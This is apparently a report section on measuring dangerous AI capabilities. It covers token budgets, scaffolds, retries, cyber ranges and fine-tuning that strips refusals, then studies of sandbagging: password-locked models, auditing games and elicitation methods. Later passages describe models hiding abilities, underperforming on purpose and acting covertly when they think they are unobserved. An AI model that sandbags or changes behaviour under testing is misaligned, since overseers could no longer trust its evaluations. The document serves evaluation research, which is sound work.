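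With these tools, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.71 in one attempt and 1.00 when allowed ten, which is the jump Barnett and Thiergart cite. The table gives the scores from Glazunov and Brand's own runs, in which the original prompt scored slightly lower than Meta had reported.

| Model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
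| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

Retries alone don't explain the jump. Twenty attempts with the original prompt got GPT-4 Turbo only to 0.20, and all of those successes earned half marks for an input of roughly the right length. Glazunov and Brand tested the tools as a set, so the exact contribution of each is unknown. The code browser probably mattered least, since the programs were short enough to read whole. The debugger and Python probably mattered more, because full marks require exact bytes in exact places. A model without tools has to work these out without running any code, and it gets no feedback if it is off by one. Permission to reason before answering probably helped as well.

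The two smaller models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, gained much less from the same tools. The tools help only if a model chains several calls correctly, and smaller models do this less reliably. The prompt also lowered their scores. Meta's version never mentioned that the program had a flaw to exploit, and Naptime kept that omission. Adding one sentence saying so raised Flash's score over twenty attempts from 0.26 to 0.72, and the researchers expected GPT-3.5 Turbo to improve similarly. Any attacker would have told the model what he wanted, so the lower score was a clear case of under-elicitation.

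The jump from 5% to 100% is an extreme case, as the gains were smaller on CyberSecEval 2's other memory tasks, where the model has to crash a more complicated program. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.16 in Meta's test to 0.76 with Naptime and twenty attempts, but part of this came from changes to the test. Glazunov and Brand had added software that detects memory errors, which doubled the single-attempt score to 0.32 without the new tools. They also found that many of the programs had an unintended, easy way to crash. When they removed it and used the error detector both with and without Naptime, Naptime raised the score from 0.26 to 0.32 in one attempt and from 0.32 to 0.55 in twenty.

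The two researchers noted that even a model with a perfect score on these tasks would be far from doing real security research. The test always contains a bug that the model can reach by typing an input, but in real software much of the work is finding the right place to look. Still, according to Willison (2024), by November 2024 the same team had used a successor to Naptime, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, to find a previously unreported flaw in the SQLite database software. One discovery doesn't give a success rate, but it shows that a model that scored 0.01 on the original buffer-overflow test could help specialists find a real flaw.

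### Raising the token limit

By 2026 evaluators routinely gave models tools, but they still stopped each run after a fixed number of tokens or steps. These limits had seemed harmless because older models lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes, so a longer run mostly cost more money. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by the AI Security Institute (AISI) in March 2026, describes tests in which AISI and the security company Irregular raised the limits. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, each of which is one round of acting and reading the result. No model can fit 50 million tokens in its context window, so the scaffold replaced older parts of the record with summaries.

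Success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token count, so each doubling of the token limit added about the same number of percentage points. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, models succeeded only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Models released in November 2025 gained more from the extra tokens than older ones and could make productive use of 10 to 50 times the usual limit. The runs were enough to show that the effect exists, but too few to estimate the success rates precisely.

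*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to other subjects. The study tested six models, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, on five benchmarks with the same simple scaffold. Each model had ten runs at every task. Five runs gave feedback after each answer, either whether it was right or what partial score it had earned, and the other five confirmed only that the answer had been saved. A model could submit up to 999 answers per run, but the run ended if it gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. The table shows how much the average score rose between the limit that published tests usually set and the study's much higher limit.

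| Benchmark | Subject | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit in the study (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
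| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two software benchmarks gained little because their usual limits were already generous. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the institute's budget research, reports that scores on them did rise from a lower starting limit, by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. The mathematics figure is rough because it comes from only twelve problems and the gain varied widely between models.

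On HealthBench, by contrast, McFadyen and colleagues raised the usual limit of 16,000 tokens more than 600-fold and scores barely improved, because every model's score had levelled off within the usual limit. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an attack, which a model giving medical advice cannot do.

Submitting several answers did help on HealthBench. The share of runs with at least one answer above a fixed mark was 14 percentage points higher than the share whose first answer was above it, and nearly all of this gain came within three answers. But this counts the best answer, so the gain depends on someone knowing which answer that is. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or the last answer, HealthBench results fell more than those of any other benchmark, because models often reached a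 good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

An attacker may also be unable to tell which of a model's answers is right. A novice who gets ten different answers about a laboratory procedure may have this problem, and it could take weeks of work to find the right one. Someone breaking into a computer usually knows at once whether an attempt has worked, so he can make good use of a large budget and many tries. A test that scores the best of ten answers is therefore fairly realistic for the computer intruder but overstates what the novice can do.

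### Why a limit cuts off the longest tasks first

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given probability, where length is the time a skilled person would need. AISI uses 80%. When it raised the token limit on its narrow security tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million, the estimated time horizon of frontier models rose from about 2 hours to about 14.

Longer tasks need more tokens. AISI took 78 of its own security tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, and compared the time a person needs for each with the fewest tokens any model had used to solve it. The tokens needed grew as a power of the human time, with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs five to ten times as many tokens. Wasteful runs can't explain this pattern, because the comparison uses only the most efficient successful run for each task.

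Suppose a model needs 1 million tokens for a task that takes an expert half an hour, and 5 to 10 million for a five-hour task of the same kind. With a limit of 2.5 million, it has enough tokens to make mistakes and recover on the short task, but it can't finish the long one even if it has the necessary skill. The evaluators would record the same failure whether the model was halfway to the solution or making no progress. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model reached the end with a budget below 30 million tokens.

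A low token limit also makes progress look slower. Newer models benefit more from extra tokens, so stopping every model early understates how much better they are. For models released over the previous year, AISI found that the frontier trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated, at the lower limit, that time horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. A 60% steeper trend would mean doubling every 2.9 months, although the two estimates cover different periods. A government that plans around the slower trend may expect dangerous abilities to arrive later than they do.

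The 14-hour figure is uncertain. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the longest task in AISI's suite takes a person 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. An estimate of 14 hours therefore extends the fitted curve beyond any task the models attempted. The article also says that without a budget limit, the newest models succeed so often that their horizon can't be calculated. There is little doubt that a larger budget raises the horizon considerably, but the sevenfold estimate is much less certain.

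AISI still uses the 2.5-million limit to track trends, since results are only comparable over time if the conditions stay the same. This is reasonable as long as nobody treats the capped score as the most a model can do. But even tracking trends this way is becoming difficult, because one of the newest models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt within the limit.

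AISI is developing methods to predict the results of runs with large token budgets from runs with small ones. Jones and colleagues could extrapolate from a small sample of requests because it already contained a range of probabilities. Evaluators don't get such a range from a long attack if they score only the final result. A model that needs 30 million tokens to complete a task will fail at 1, 5 and 10 million, and so will a model that can never complete it, so evaluators can't tell the two apart from the smaller runs. Scoring partial progress, such as the number of steps completed, gives evaluators something to extrapolate, although the model may still get stuck at a later step.

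### Training by stand-in attackers

An attacker with a copy of a model's weights can also retrain it. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) examines how much someone could improve an open model without outside help. The researchers used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and security exercises from a high-school competition, and limited themselves to eight hours on one high-end processor, which cost less than $36.

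They compared five ways of using this budget: more attempts, longer attempts, letting the model revise its own instructions after a failure, letting it redesign its working procedure, and training it on its own successes. In a single attempt, the unimproved model solved 58% of the 36 test exercises. The best methods raised this score by more than 40%, to above 81%, which is about eight more exercises. Revising the instructions worked best. Training on just 33 successful runs also helped with exercises the model hadn't seen, but longer training made its attempts more alike, so it gained less from retrying.

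Most of the improvement depends on being able to start again after a failure. Wei and colleagues distinguish targets that an attacker can reset or copy, such as a program on his own computer, from targets on which failed attempts have lasting effects, such as a login page that locks the account after several wrong passwords. Against targets of the second kind, he may get only one try. He can still prepare in advance by training the model or redesigning its procedure, but this takes more computing, and in the experiment it produced less improvement than retrying did on a small computing budget.

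*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker with far more resources. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models, its researchers played an adversary with strong technical skills, specialist training data and a computing budget of over a million dollars. They used OpenAI's own training methods on the larger of the two models. They first trained it to refuse almost nothing, which did not reduce its general ability, and then trained it further on either biology or security tasks.

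The biology scores rose substantially. On a set of long written questions about biological threats, the original model scored zero because it refused to answer, and the retrained model did better than the human experts. The retrained model still fell well short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had made training data for that skill. Most of the overall gain came from removing refusals and letting the model use a web browser. Asking the model the same question many times and taking the most common answer did not improve the scores.

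The security scores barely changed. The improvement on professional-level exercises was within the margin of error, and the model never succeeded in any of five simulated networks without hints. The original model had not refused any of the security tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon.

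In one experiment $36 bought a large improvement, while in the other a million-dollar attacker gained almost nothing. This is because the exercises in the first were much easier, and its largest gains came from retrying and revising prompts rather than from training. OpenAI's model had also already been trained extensively to use tools, which left less for an attacker to add. Wallace and colleagues found that retries would help their model too, but very slowly. They estimated that it would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set. A well-funded attacker searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably couldn't. The gain from elicitation depends on how good the starting setup was and how hard the tasks are, so the gain measured in one test doesn't reliably predict the gain in another.

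OpenAI used these results in its decision to release the models. Its researchers call the study a worst case but acknowledge that a determined attacker could do better. Their scaffolds were simple, their training data was limited, and their security exercises included no real, undiscovered flaws. They had also removed some biological material from the model's original training data, which an attacker could put back. One check suggested that restoring it would not bring an easy gain, because the model did about as well on biology as a similar OpenAI model trained on the fuller data.

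The study gives stronger evidence that the release added little to the danger from open models already available to download. OpenAI retrained its own model but not the rival models, so the comparison understates what an attacker could do with the rivals. Even with this advantage, OpenAI's model was only slightly ahead on biology.

### From single tasks to simulated networks

More effort on the same tasks does not make them more like a real attack. A capture-the-flag exercise tests one skill at a time, whereas a real intrusion links dozens of steps across several machines. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that models often do well at individual tasks but fail when they have to put those tasks in order or deal with errors they caused themselves.

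To test whole attacks, AISI built two simulated networks, called cyber ranges. "The Last Ones" is a company network in which an attack takes 32 steps, from looking around to taking over the whole network. "Cooling Tower" centres on operational technology, the computers that control physical machinery. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level single exercises and was the first to complete The Last Ones, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

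Multiplying scores from single exercises could not have predicted the result on the network. If each of the 32 steps had an independent 73% chance of success, the model would finish about once in 24,000 attempts. To finish three times in ten, it would need a success rate of about 96% per step. Many steps are probably easier than an expert-level exercise, and the model can retry a failed step without losing its earlier progress.

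In the first evaluation, Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. A later version of the same model completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six, according to AISI. A test result can therefore become outdated before the developer releases a model under a new name.

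Both networks are easier to attack than many real ones. The attacker starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI also notes that the networks have no active defenders and little of the defensive software that companies often use, and that the model faces no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. The institute concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, poorly defended and vulnerable company networks once it has access, but does not claim to know how the model would do against well-defended ones.

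*AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested six AI systems under more hostile conditions, across several simulated networks. The systems completed a good share of the tasks, but they often missed hidden ways in, and their results varied from run to run. They also fell for honeypots, which are decoys that alert defenders, and left warning signs when defences were present. A real defender who noticed this could end the attack early, so a score from an undefended network probably overstates a model's chances against a company that watches its systems closely.

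Evaluators cannot easily say how much it overstates them. A model that makes a lot of noise when noise has no consequences might be quieter if instructed to be, and quieter attacks might take longer or fail more often. Evaluators can only find out by adding defenders. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a report from the American research institute RAND, but warn that such tests cost much more and that their results depend on the defenders' skill.

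Defenders can also use AI, but they may benefit less from a larger budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) used completed runs to estimate how each model would have scored with a smaller budget. On attack exercises, scores rose with spending. On defensive investigations, the highest-scoring model cost less to run than some others, and extra spending brought no meaningful improvement. The paper used only one benchmark for each side, but its results suggest that a budget increase that improves attackers' performance won't necessarily improve that of the defenders they would face.

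### Internet access

Evaluators often cut a model off from the internet, either for safety or to stop it looking up the answers. The model then has to rely on what it remembers from training and the tools the evaluators have installed, whereas a real attacker can search for recent research and download software. Where the useful knowledge is scattered across published papers, as in biology, scores from a test without internet access are likely to be too low. A browser was one of the main reasons for the higher biology scores in OpenAI's study.

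A model with unrestricted internet access can score too high on a test because it can look up solutions to old security competitions, which are widely available online. It would find no published instructions for breaking into a particular company. Wallace and colleagues therefore gave their model a browser but blocked sites that contained solutions, along with any page that included the hidden answer or, in most cases, the name of the exercise. They saw no cheating. Even after training with the browser, the model didn't try to use it in 74% of cases, and what it found helped it make progress in only 4%, so removing internet access would have made little difference on these exercises.

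Another solution is to write questions whose answers aren't online, so the model can search the web as freely as an attacker could without simply looking up the answer. For one of the biology tests in the study, scientists with doctorates described laboratory procedures that they had used themselves and that aren't on the web. They then wrote questions about what would go wrong if someone made a particular mistake.

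Whether to allow outside information also depends on whether evaluators want to estimate the attacker's total ability or the model's contribution to it. Wei and colleagues allowed none because it would have been unclear whether the model or the source had caused the improvement. But evaluators can estimate the model's contribution, or uplift, by allowing internet access and comparing the result with what people achieve using the internet alone.

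### What a given attacker could afford

McFadyen and colleagues suggest reading the low end of a budget curve as evidence about attackers with few resources and the high end as evidence about well-funded ones. That is sensible in principle, but in computer security even the high end is now cheap. AISI's attempts under a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Zhang's novice, who has up to $1,000, could afford about a hundred attempts at the average cost.

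A novice doesn't need to build his own scaffold either. In an earlier RAND study, people given eight hours and a chatbot from August 2025 almost never solved the harder security challenges, even if they had a technical background. Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a coding tool that anyone can install, running two of Anthropic's models from early 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no real security knowledge, and the researchers did little more than deal with stalled processes. A test that represents a novice by limiting the model to a small budget and a chat window would now badly understate what a novice can do.

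A maximum-effort score is most likely to overstate the risk from a novice when the effort includes retraining the model. Few people have a million dollars' worth of computing, a leading laboratory's training methods and experts to prepare the data. Wallace and colleagues point out that even assembling some of their biology data took more expertise than a novice would have. But only one person has to do this work if he shares the result. Versions of open models that no longer refuse requests are already freely available, so evaluators should assume that a novice can get one. They have less reason to assume that he can get a model with expensive specialist training until someone has published one.

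Irregular proposes comparing tokens and retries on the same scale by using the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. When the token budget per attempt is very small, hardly any attempts succeed, so each success is expensive. The cost per success falls as the budget grows, but later rises again because the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on their difficult tasks.

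An attacker may prefer a token budget that costs more per success if it leads to fewer failures. Suppose an attempt limited to 2 million tokens costs 40 cents and succeeds 5% of the time, and an attempt limited to 50 million tokens costs $10 and succeeds 30% of the time. A success then costs $8 on average with short attempts and about $33 with long ones. Short attempts are the better choice for someone looking for flaws in a program on his own computer, where failures alert no one. On a live network, each failure might alert the defenders. Short attempts fail an average of 19 times before the first success, compared with about two times for long ones, so the extra $25 is worth paying.

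A realistic test of the computer security risk from novices would therefore allow a large token budget, a good public scaffold and a model that doesn't refuse. It would exclude expensive private training and set the retry limit according to the target. The result would need regular updating because, as AISI points out, token prices keep falling, so a novice may later be able to afford a budget that only a well-funded group can afford today.

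## Experiments with models that hide what they can do

More tokens and better tools raise a score only if the model fully uses them. A model that sandbags will keep failing a task it could complete. Fine-tuning may help, because training on correct answers can remove the underperformance. But evaluators can rarely train a model on every dangerous task, so they have to train it on some and draw conclusions about the others. This works only if training that brings out an ability on one task also brings out abilities on the rest.

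Nobody knows for certain whether an ordinary model is hiding anything. Researchers therefore train a model to hide an ability they know it has, then check how much of that ability an evaluator can recover.

### Password-locked models

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) introduced the design that later experiments have followed. A password-locked model does a task well when the prompt contains a particular string, the password, and badly when it doesn't. The researchers made such models by fine-tuning them on two kinds of examples. For prompts with the password, the examples were good answers from a "strong policy", usually a version of the same model tuned for the task. For prompts without it, they were answers from a "weak policy", a much weaker model. An evaluator who doesn't know the password sees only the weak performance,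 while the researchers can use the password to measure how much ability there is to recover.

The five tasks were writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining errors in code, answering multiple-choice questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU, and a toy task in which a very small model applies a series of simple functions to four numbers. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations. The researchers suggest that this is because a multiple-choice answer carries less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise.

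Greenblatt and colleagues then tested whether training on one group of problems would help with others. They trained on 512 demonstrations from a single group, such as one area of mathematics or one set of MMLU subjects, and named the subject in each MMLU question so that the model could easily tell the groups apart. In mathematics, performance recovered as fully as if the demonstrations had come from every group. Training also carried over between code and mathematics in a model locked on both, and it usually carried over even when each group had its own password. The results for MMLU depended on which subjects the demonstrations came from.

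This result is encouraging for narrow fine-tuning, but the model had learned to underperform on both the training problems and the test problems. Training instead on problems from an area not used in the locking was not very effective.

The quality of the demonstrations also mattered. Locked models given demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model, did better than Llama 7B but often fell far short of their hidden ability, however many demonstrations they received. Anthropic had tested its Claude 3 model for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and Greenblatt and colleagues argue that this result weakens the conclusions of such tests.

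If evaluators have no good demonstrations but can recognise a correct answer, they can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers. This recovered most of the hidden performance on the two coding tasks. It did worse in mathematics, where the weak policy was so poor that the locked model produced few correct answers to reward.

### Five tasks for training and five for testing

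Redwood Research describes a case in which narrow fine-tuning could fail even with perfect demonstrations. Suppose evaluators collect ten dangerous tasks and randomly choose five for training and five for testing. One of the test tasks is collusion, meaning secret cooperation with another AI system. If the model underperforms only on collusion, it does its best on all five training tasks, so the training never penalises the underperformance. The model could therefore still do badly at collusion after training, and this wouldn't show that it can't collude.

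Random assignment would solve this problem if there were enough tasks. With ten, its effectiveness depends on how many tasks the model underperforms on. If it underperforms on one, there is a 50% chance that the task ends up in the test set, so the model is never trained on it. The chance that every affected task ends up there falls to 22% for two tasks and 0.4% for five. The split therefore protects well against a model that hides its abilities broadly, but not against one that hides a single ability.

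Evaluators could write several versions of each task and put some in each set. Training would then cover collusion, but the more the two sets overlap, the more likely the model is to learn the skill from the training examples. A high score would no longer show that it had the ability before training.

Redwood also points out that narrow underperformance is easier to notice. If a model does well on four related tasks and fails an easier fifth, evaluators have reason to investigate. This comparison helps less with unusual abilities, because nobody knows what score to expect.

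### The auditing games

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested how well evaluators could find hidden abilities when they didn't know which models had them. The researchers came from AISI, the nonprofit FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, underperformed unless the input contained a trigger. Cedar did this on many tasks, and Oak only on capture-the-flag exercises. The other three were benign, although the red team had given two of them harmless quirks, such as switching languages mid-answer.

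A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbagging models. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. It then had another 80 person-hours in which it could also train the models. The table shows how likely the team thought each model was to be sandbagging.

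| Model | Truth | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperforms on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperforms on one task | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the team was right about only one model, Oak, and wrongly flagged all three benign models. Its report concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The game's rules rewarded extreme percentages, so the team probably overstated its confidence, but its ranking of the models was also wrong. The correct verdict on Oak was partly luck, because the team was most suspicious of Oak's results on a set of reasoning problems where Oak was not underperforming.

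The false alarms had several causes. The quirks made harmless mistakes look deliberate and set off the probes. Different prompts raised the scores of benign models about as much as those of sandbagging ones. Yew was a copy of a small model that the team already trusted, padded to look larger, so the team expected more from it and treated its ordinary failures as suspicious. In an earlier practice game with simpler models and no quirks, the blue team raised no false alarms but missed one of the two sandbagging models.

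Training helped, but even with it only two of the blue team's five verdicts were correct. The team fine-tuned the model under test on a single transcript of a stronger model solving a task. Cedar's scores rose sharply on the tasks where it had been underperforming, and the gains carried over to other tasks. For example, training on one science question raised its score on the capture-the-flag exercises by 17 percentage points.

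The same approach misled the team about Oak. They ran out of time to train it on a capture-the-flag exercise, so they trained it on reasoning and programming tasks and checked whether its capture-the-flag score rose. It didn't, and they concluded that Oak was probably benign. The researchers later found that one capture-the-flag demonstration would have raised that score by about 35 points. Oak underperformed on one kind of task, and training on other kinds didn't correct it, which is the failure Redwood described.

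Training models to stop refusing harmful requests did not bring out the hidden abilities either. Refusals fell almost to zero, but scores on most other tasks went down. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a helpful-only model performs as well as it can. Some earlier experiments had better results with this method, but Taylor and colleagues note that those experiments often used training examples much closer to the test tasks.

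The researchers could not estimate how often such methods succeed in general, because they had only ten models across the two games and one blue team. They recommend training models on demonstrations of the test task without waiting for proof of sandbagging. A single demonstration restored full performance on that task in both sandbagging models. Determining which models had been sandbagging was much harder.

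### Revealing an ability and teaching it

Training Oak on one demonstration raised its score by 35 points, but the trigger that unlocked its hidden ability raised it by only 13. The training therefore did more than remove the sandbagging. It may have taught Oak something new, or corrected ordinary weaknesses, such as errors in using the tools. Evaluators who attributed the whole rise to hidden ability would have overestimated the sandbagging.

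Greenblatt and colleagues informally define a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, where a reasonable prompt doesn't supply the ability itself. For example, the prompt can ask the model to translate French words like a professional translator, but it can't include a French–English dictionary. The same test applies to demonstrations. One worked solution can't contain everything needed to solve hundreds of different problems, so if a model can solve them after one demonstration, it probably had most of the ability already.

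To check that training has revealed an existing ability, evaluators can use very few demonstrations and measure improvement on problems that those demonstrations do not help to solve. For example, Cedar improved on security exercises after one science question, which would contain almost nothing about breaking into computers. If a model improves only after thousands of examples, or only on near copies of them, the training may have taught the skill.

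To check whether a demonstration taught a model the skill, evaluators can change the task so that copying the demonstration no longer works. One task in the auditing games was noughts and crosses against a computer opponent that always answered a given sequence of moves in the same way. After seeing one successful game, most models scored close to 100% because they could repeat the moves. If the opponent varied its replies, only a model that could already play would keep that advantage.

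Neither check shows that a model was hiding anything deliberately. The blue team's trusted model also gained 10 points on a set of reasoning problems after training on a programming example. Training revealed an ability the model already had, which earlier testing had missed because of ordinary under-elicitation. Comparing the model under test with a trusted model of similar strength helps, although trusted models in the auditing games varied a lot in how they responded.

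Taught ability should count towards the risk only if the attacker could fine-tune the model in a similar way.

### Different models and different ways of hiding

A single demonstration worked very well in the auditing games, but both sandbagging models were versions of Llama 3.3 that the red team had trained to underperform in similar ways. *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 paper by Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, compared elicitation techniques on password-locked models and on "circuit-broken" models, which the researchers made with a different training technique. Taylor and colleagues cite the paper as further evidence that fine-tuning on a few examples brings out password-locked abilities.

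Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) used the same models in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* and got less reassuring results. They compared fine-tuning with simple prompting and with a new method that adjusts only the parts of the network whose activity changes most when a model underperforms. The table shows accuracy after each treatment for each kind of hiding, both in a base model and in a version tuned to follow instructions.

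| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruction-tuned | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Full fine-tuning | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
| Adjusting selected parts | 52% | 52% | 57% | 39% |

Five examples in the prompt worked far better than fine-tuning on the password-locked models, but far worse on the circuit-broken base model. An evaluator who used only one of these methods would have badly underestimated at least one model. The fine-tuning used only a small number of demonstrations, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues had needed hundreds for multiple-choice questions, so more training might have closed some of the gap.

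Niyigaba and colleagues also studied four larger models that they had instructed to underperform. Showing the models five solved examples raised the MMLU score of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B from 27% to 73%, but lowered that of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model from 24% to 16%. Fine-tuning helped more consistently, although its results for Qwen varied widely between runs. The new method gave the highest average accuracy of the training-based methods on all four models and varied less. However, it requires comparing the model's activity when it is underperforming with its activity when it isn't, and evaluators may not be able to produce that contrast in a model that hides an ability without being instructed to.

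*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports more consistent success with another way of altering a model's internal activity. On eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the method recovered between 94% and 101% of the gap between locked and unlocked performance, about as much as fine-tuning did. Results on code generation varied by model, and the method recovered little on one general-purpose model. The paper leaves open whether the method would work on sandbagging that was not deliberately introduced.

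Given these results, failure under a single elicitation method is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. Evaluators learn more if they try several methods and use the highest score.

### Planted hiding and natural hiding

In all these experiments, researchers caused the underperformance by training or by instruction. A password-locked model can follow the simple rule of doing well only when the password is present. If a model underperformed without researchers intending it, its behaviour might depend on the situation in more complicated ways. Greenblatt and colleagues also point out that they had trained the good behaviour into their models shortly before hiding it, which may have made it unusually easy to bring back.

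They tested part of this concern with the toy task. They added the lock to some models after normal training and trained others to be locked from the beginning. The second kind needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, though the total was still small. This suggests that evaluators need more effort to remove a deeper lock but can still do it, at least in very small models.

Natural sandbagging could be harder or easier to deal with than the planted kind. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model with goals of its own might adapt to resist elicitation, for example by performing well whenever it appears to be in training. But such a model might have to reason about when and how to underperform, and evaluators who can read that reasoning might catch it. The red team's models didn't need to reason about this because training had already taught them when and how to underperform.

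Redwood is fairly optimistic that training can stop a model from hiding what it can do. If a model fails because of a line of reasoning that tells it to do badly, training that rewards good answers should remove that reasoning quickly, much as a few examples are enough to remove refusals. Redwood thinks success against many kinds of planted hiding would support this argument, even if none of them exactly matched hiding that arises naturally. The difference between Cedar and Oak does not contradict the argument, because training removed the underperformance wherever it was applied. The difficulty was knowing where to apply it.

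The problem is harder when a model can do something better than the people who write the demonstrations. Training it to imitate them may only bring it up to their level, just as the locked models fell short when they learned from Llama 7B. Models may also do best with methods that people wouldn't use. In RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, AI systems checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did, so imitating how an expert works could make them worse. Human demonstrators can compensate by spending a week on something the model does in five minutes, but Redwood expects this to stop working if models become far more capable than people.

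Researchers can train a model to hide an ability unless it is given a password, then test whether an elicitation method recovers the ability in full. They can judge this because the password lets them see the full ability. They can't build such a test for an ability that nobody has ever managed to bring out, so these experiments are a poor measure of how well elicitation works on such abilities.

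### What it means when a model recognises a test

A model that underperforms only in tests must be able to recognise a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in twelve models. They showed each model 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, including chats and coding sessions. They asked up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the person making the request needed the answer or wanted to assess the system. They chose the questions that worked best for each model, because questions that suit one model can make another look almost unable to tell tests from real use.

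The researchers report the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 50%. The twelve models scored between 76% and 89%, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model tested did best. The exact figures depend on which transcripts are used. For example, models tended to judge conversations written by Claude models as more realistic than those written by others, whichever model was judging.

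Asking a model whether it is being tested measures whether it can recognise a test when asked, but not whether it thinks about this unprompted. Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper limit on spontaneous recognition, provided that the models answer honestly. Remarks that models make while working give a lower limit, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic reported that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested rose from 20% to 80% during its training.

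Knowing that a model recognised a test isn't enough to tell whether its score is wrong, or in which direction. A capture-the-flag exercise is plainly an exercise, and a model may recognise it and still do its best. If the model deliberately underperforms, its score will be too low. If it recognises a public benchmark and looks up the answers, its score will be too high. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) discusses this last case.

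The same paper describes stronger evidence that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research found that a model acted covertly more often when they suppressed its reasoning about whether it was being tested, and less often when they introduced such reasoning. The experiment shows that a test of good conduct can make a model look safer than it is. It does not show that models hide their skills in capability tests, since behaving well and failing on purpose are different responses to being tested.

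To find out whether recognising a test affects a model's capability score, evaluators would have to give the model the same tasks with and without signs of testing and compare the results. A clear difference would be evidence that the score is distorted. If there were no difference, they would also need to check that the model hadn't recognised the version without those signs as a test, which becomes harder as models get better at recognising tests.

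### Why hiding matters less for misuse

Hidden abilities matter less for misuse than for the risk that a model pursues harmful aims by itself. A human attacker has to elicit a hidden ability before using it, and a red team that is better at elicitation will probably find it first. An ability that neither can elicit is of little use to the attacker, but a model acting on its own might use it without anyone eliciting it.

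The main exception is a model that underperforms only when it recognises a test, because it would perform normally for an attacker. Evaluators can reduce this risk by fine-tuning the model on demonstrations of the tasks they are worried about, which worked in the auditing games even for Oak. For misuse, they can often write these demonstrations because human experts already know how to do the tasks.

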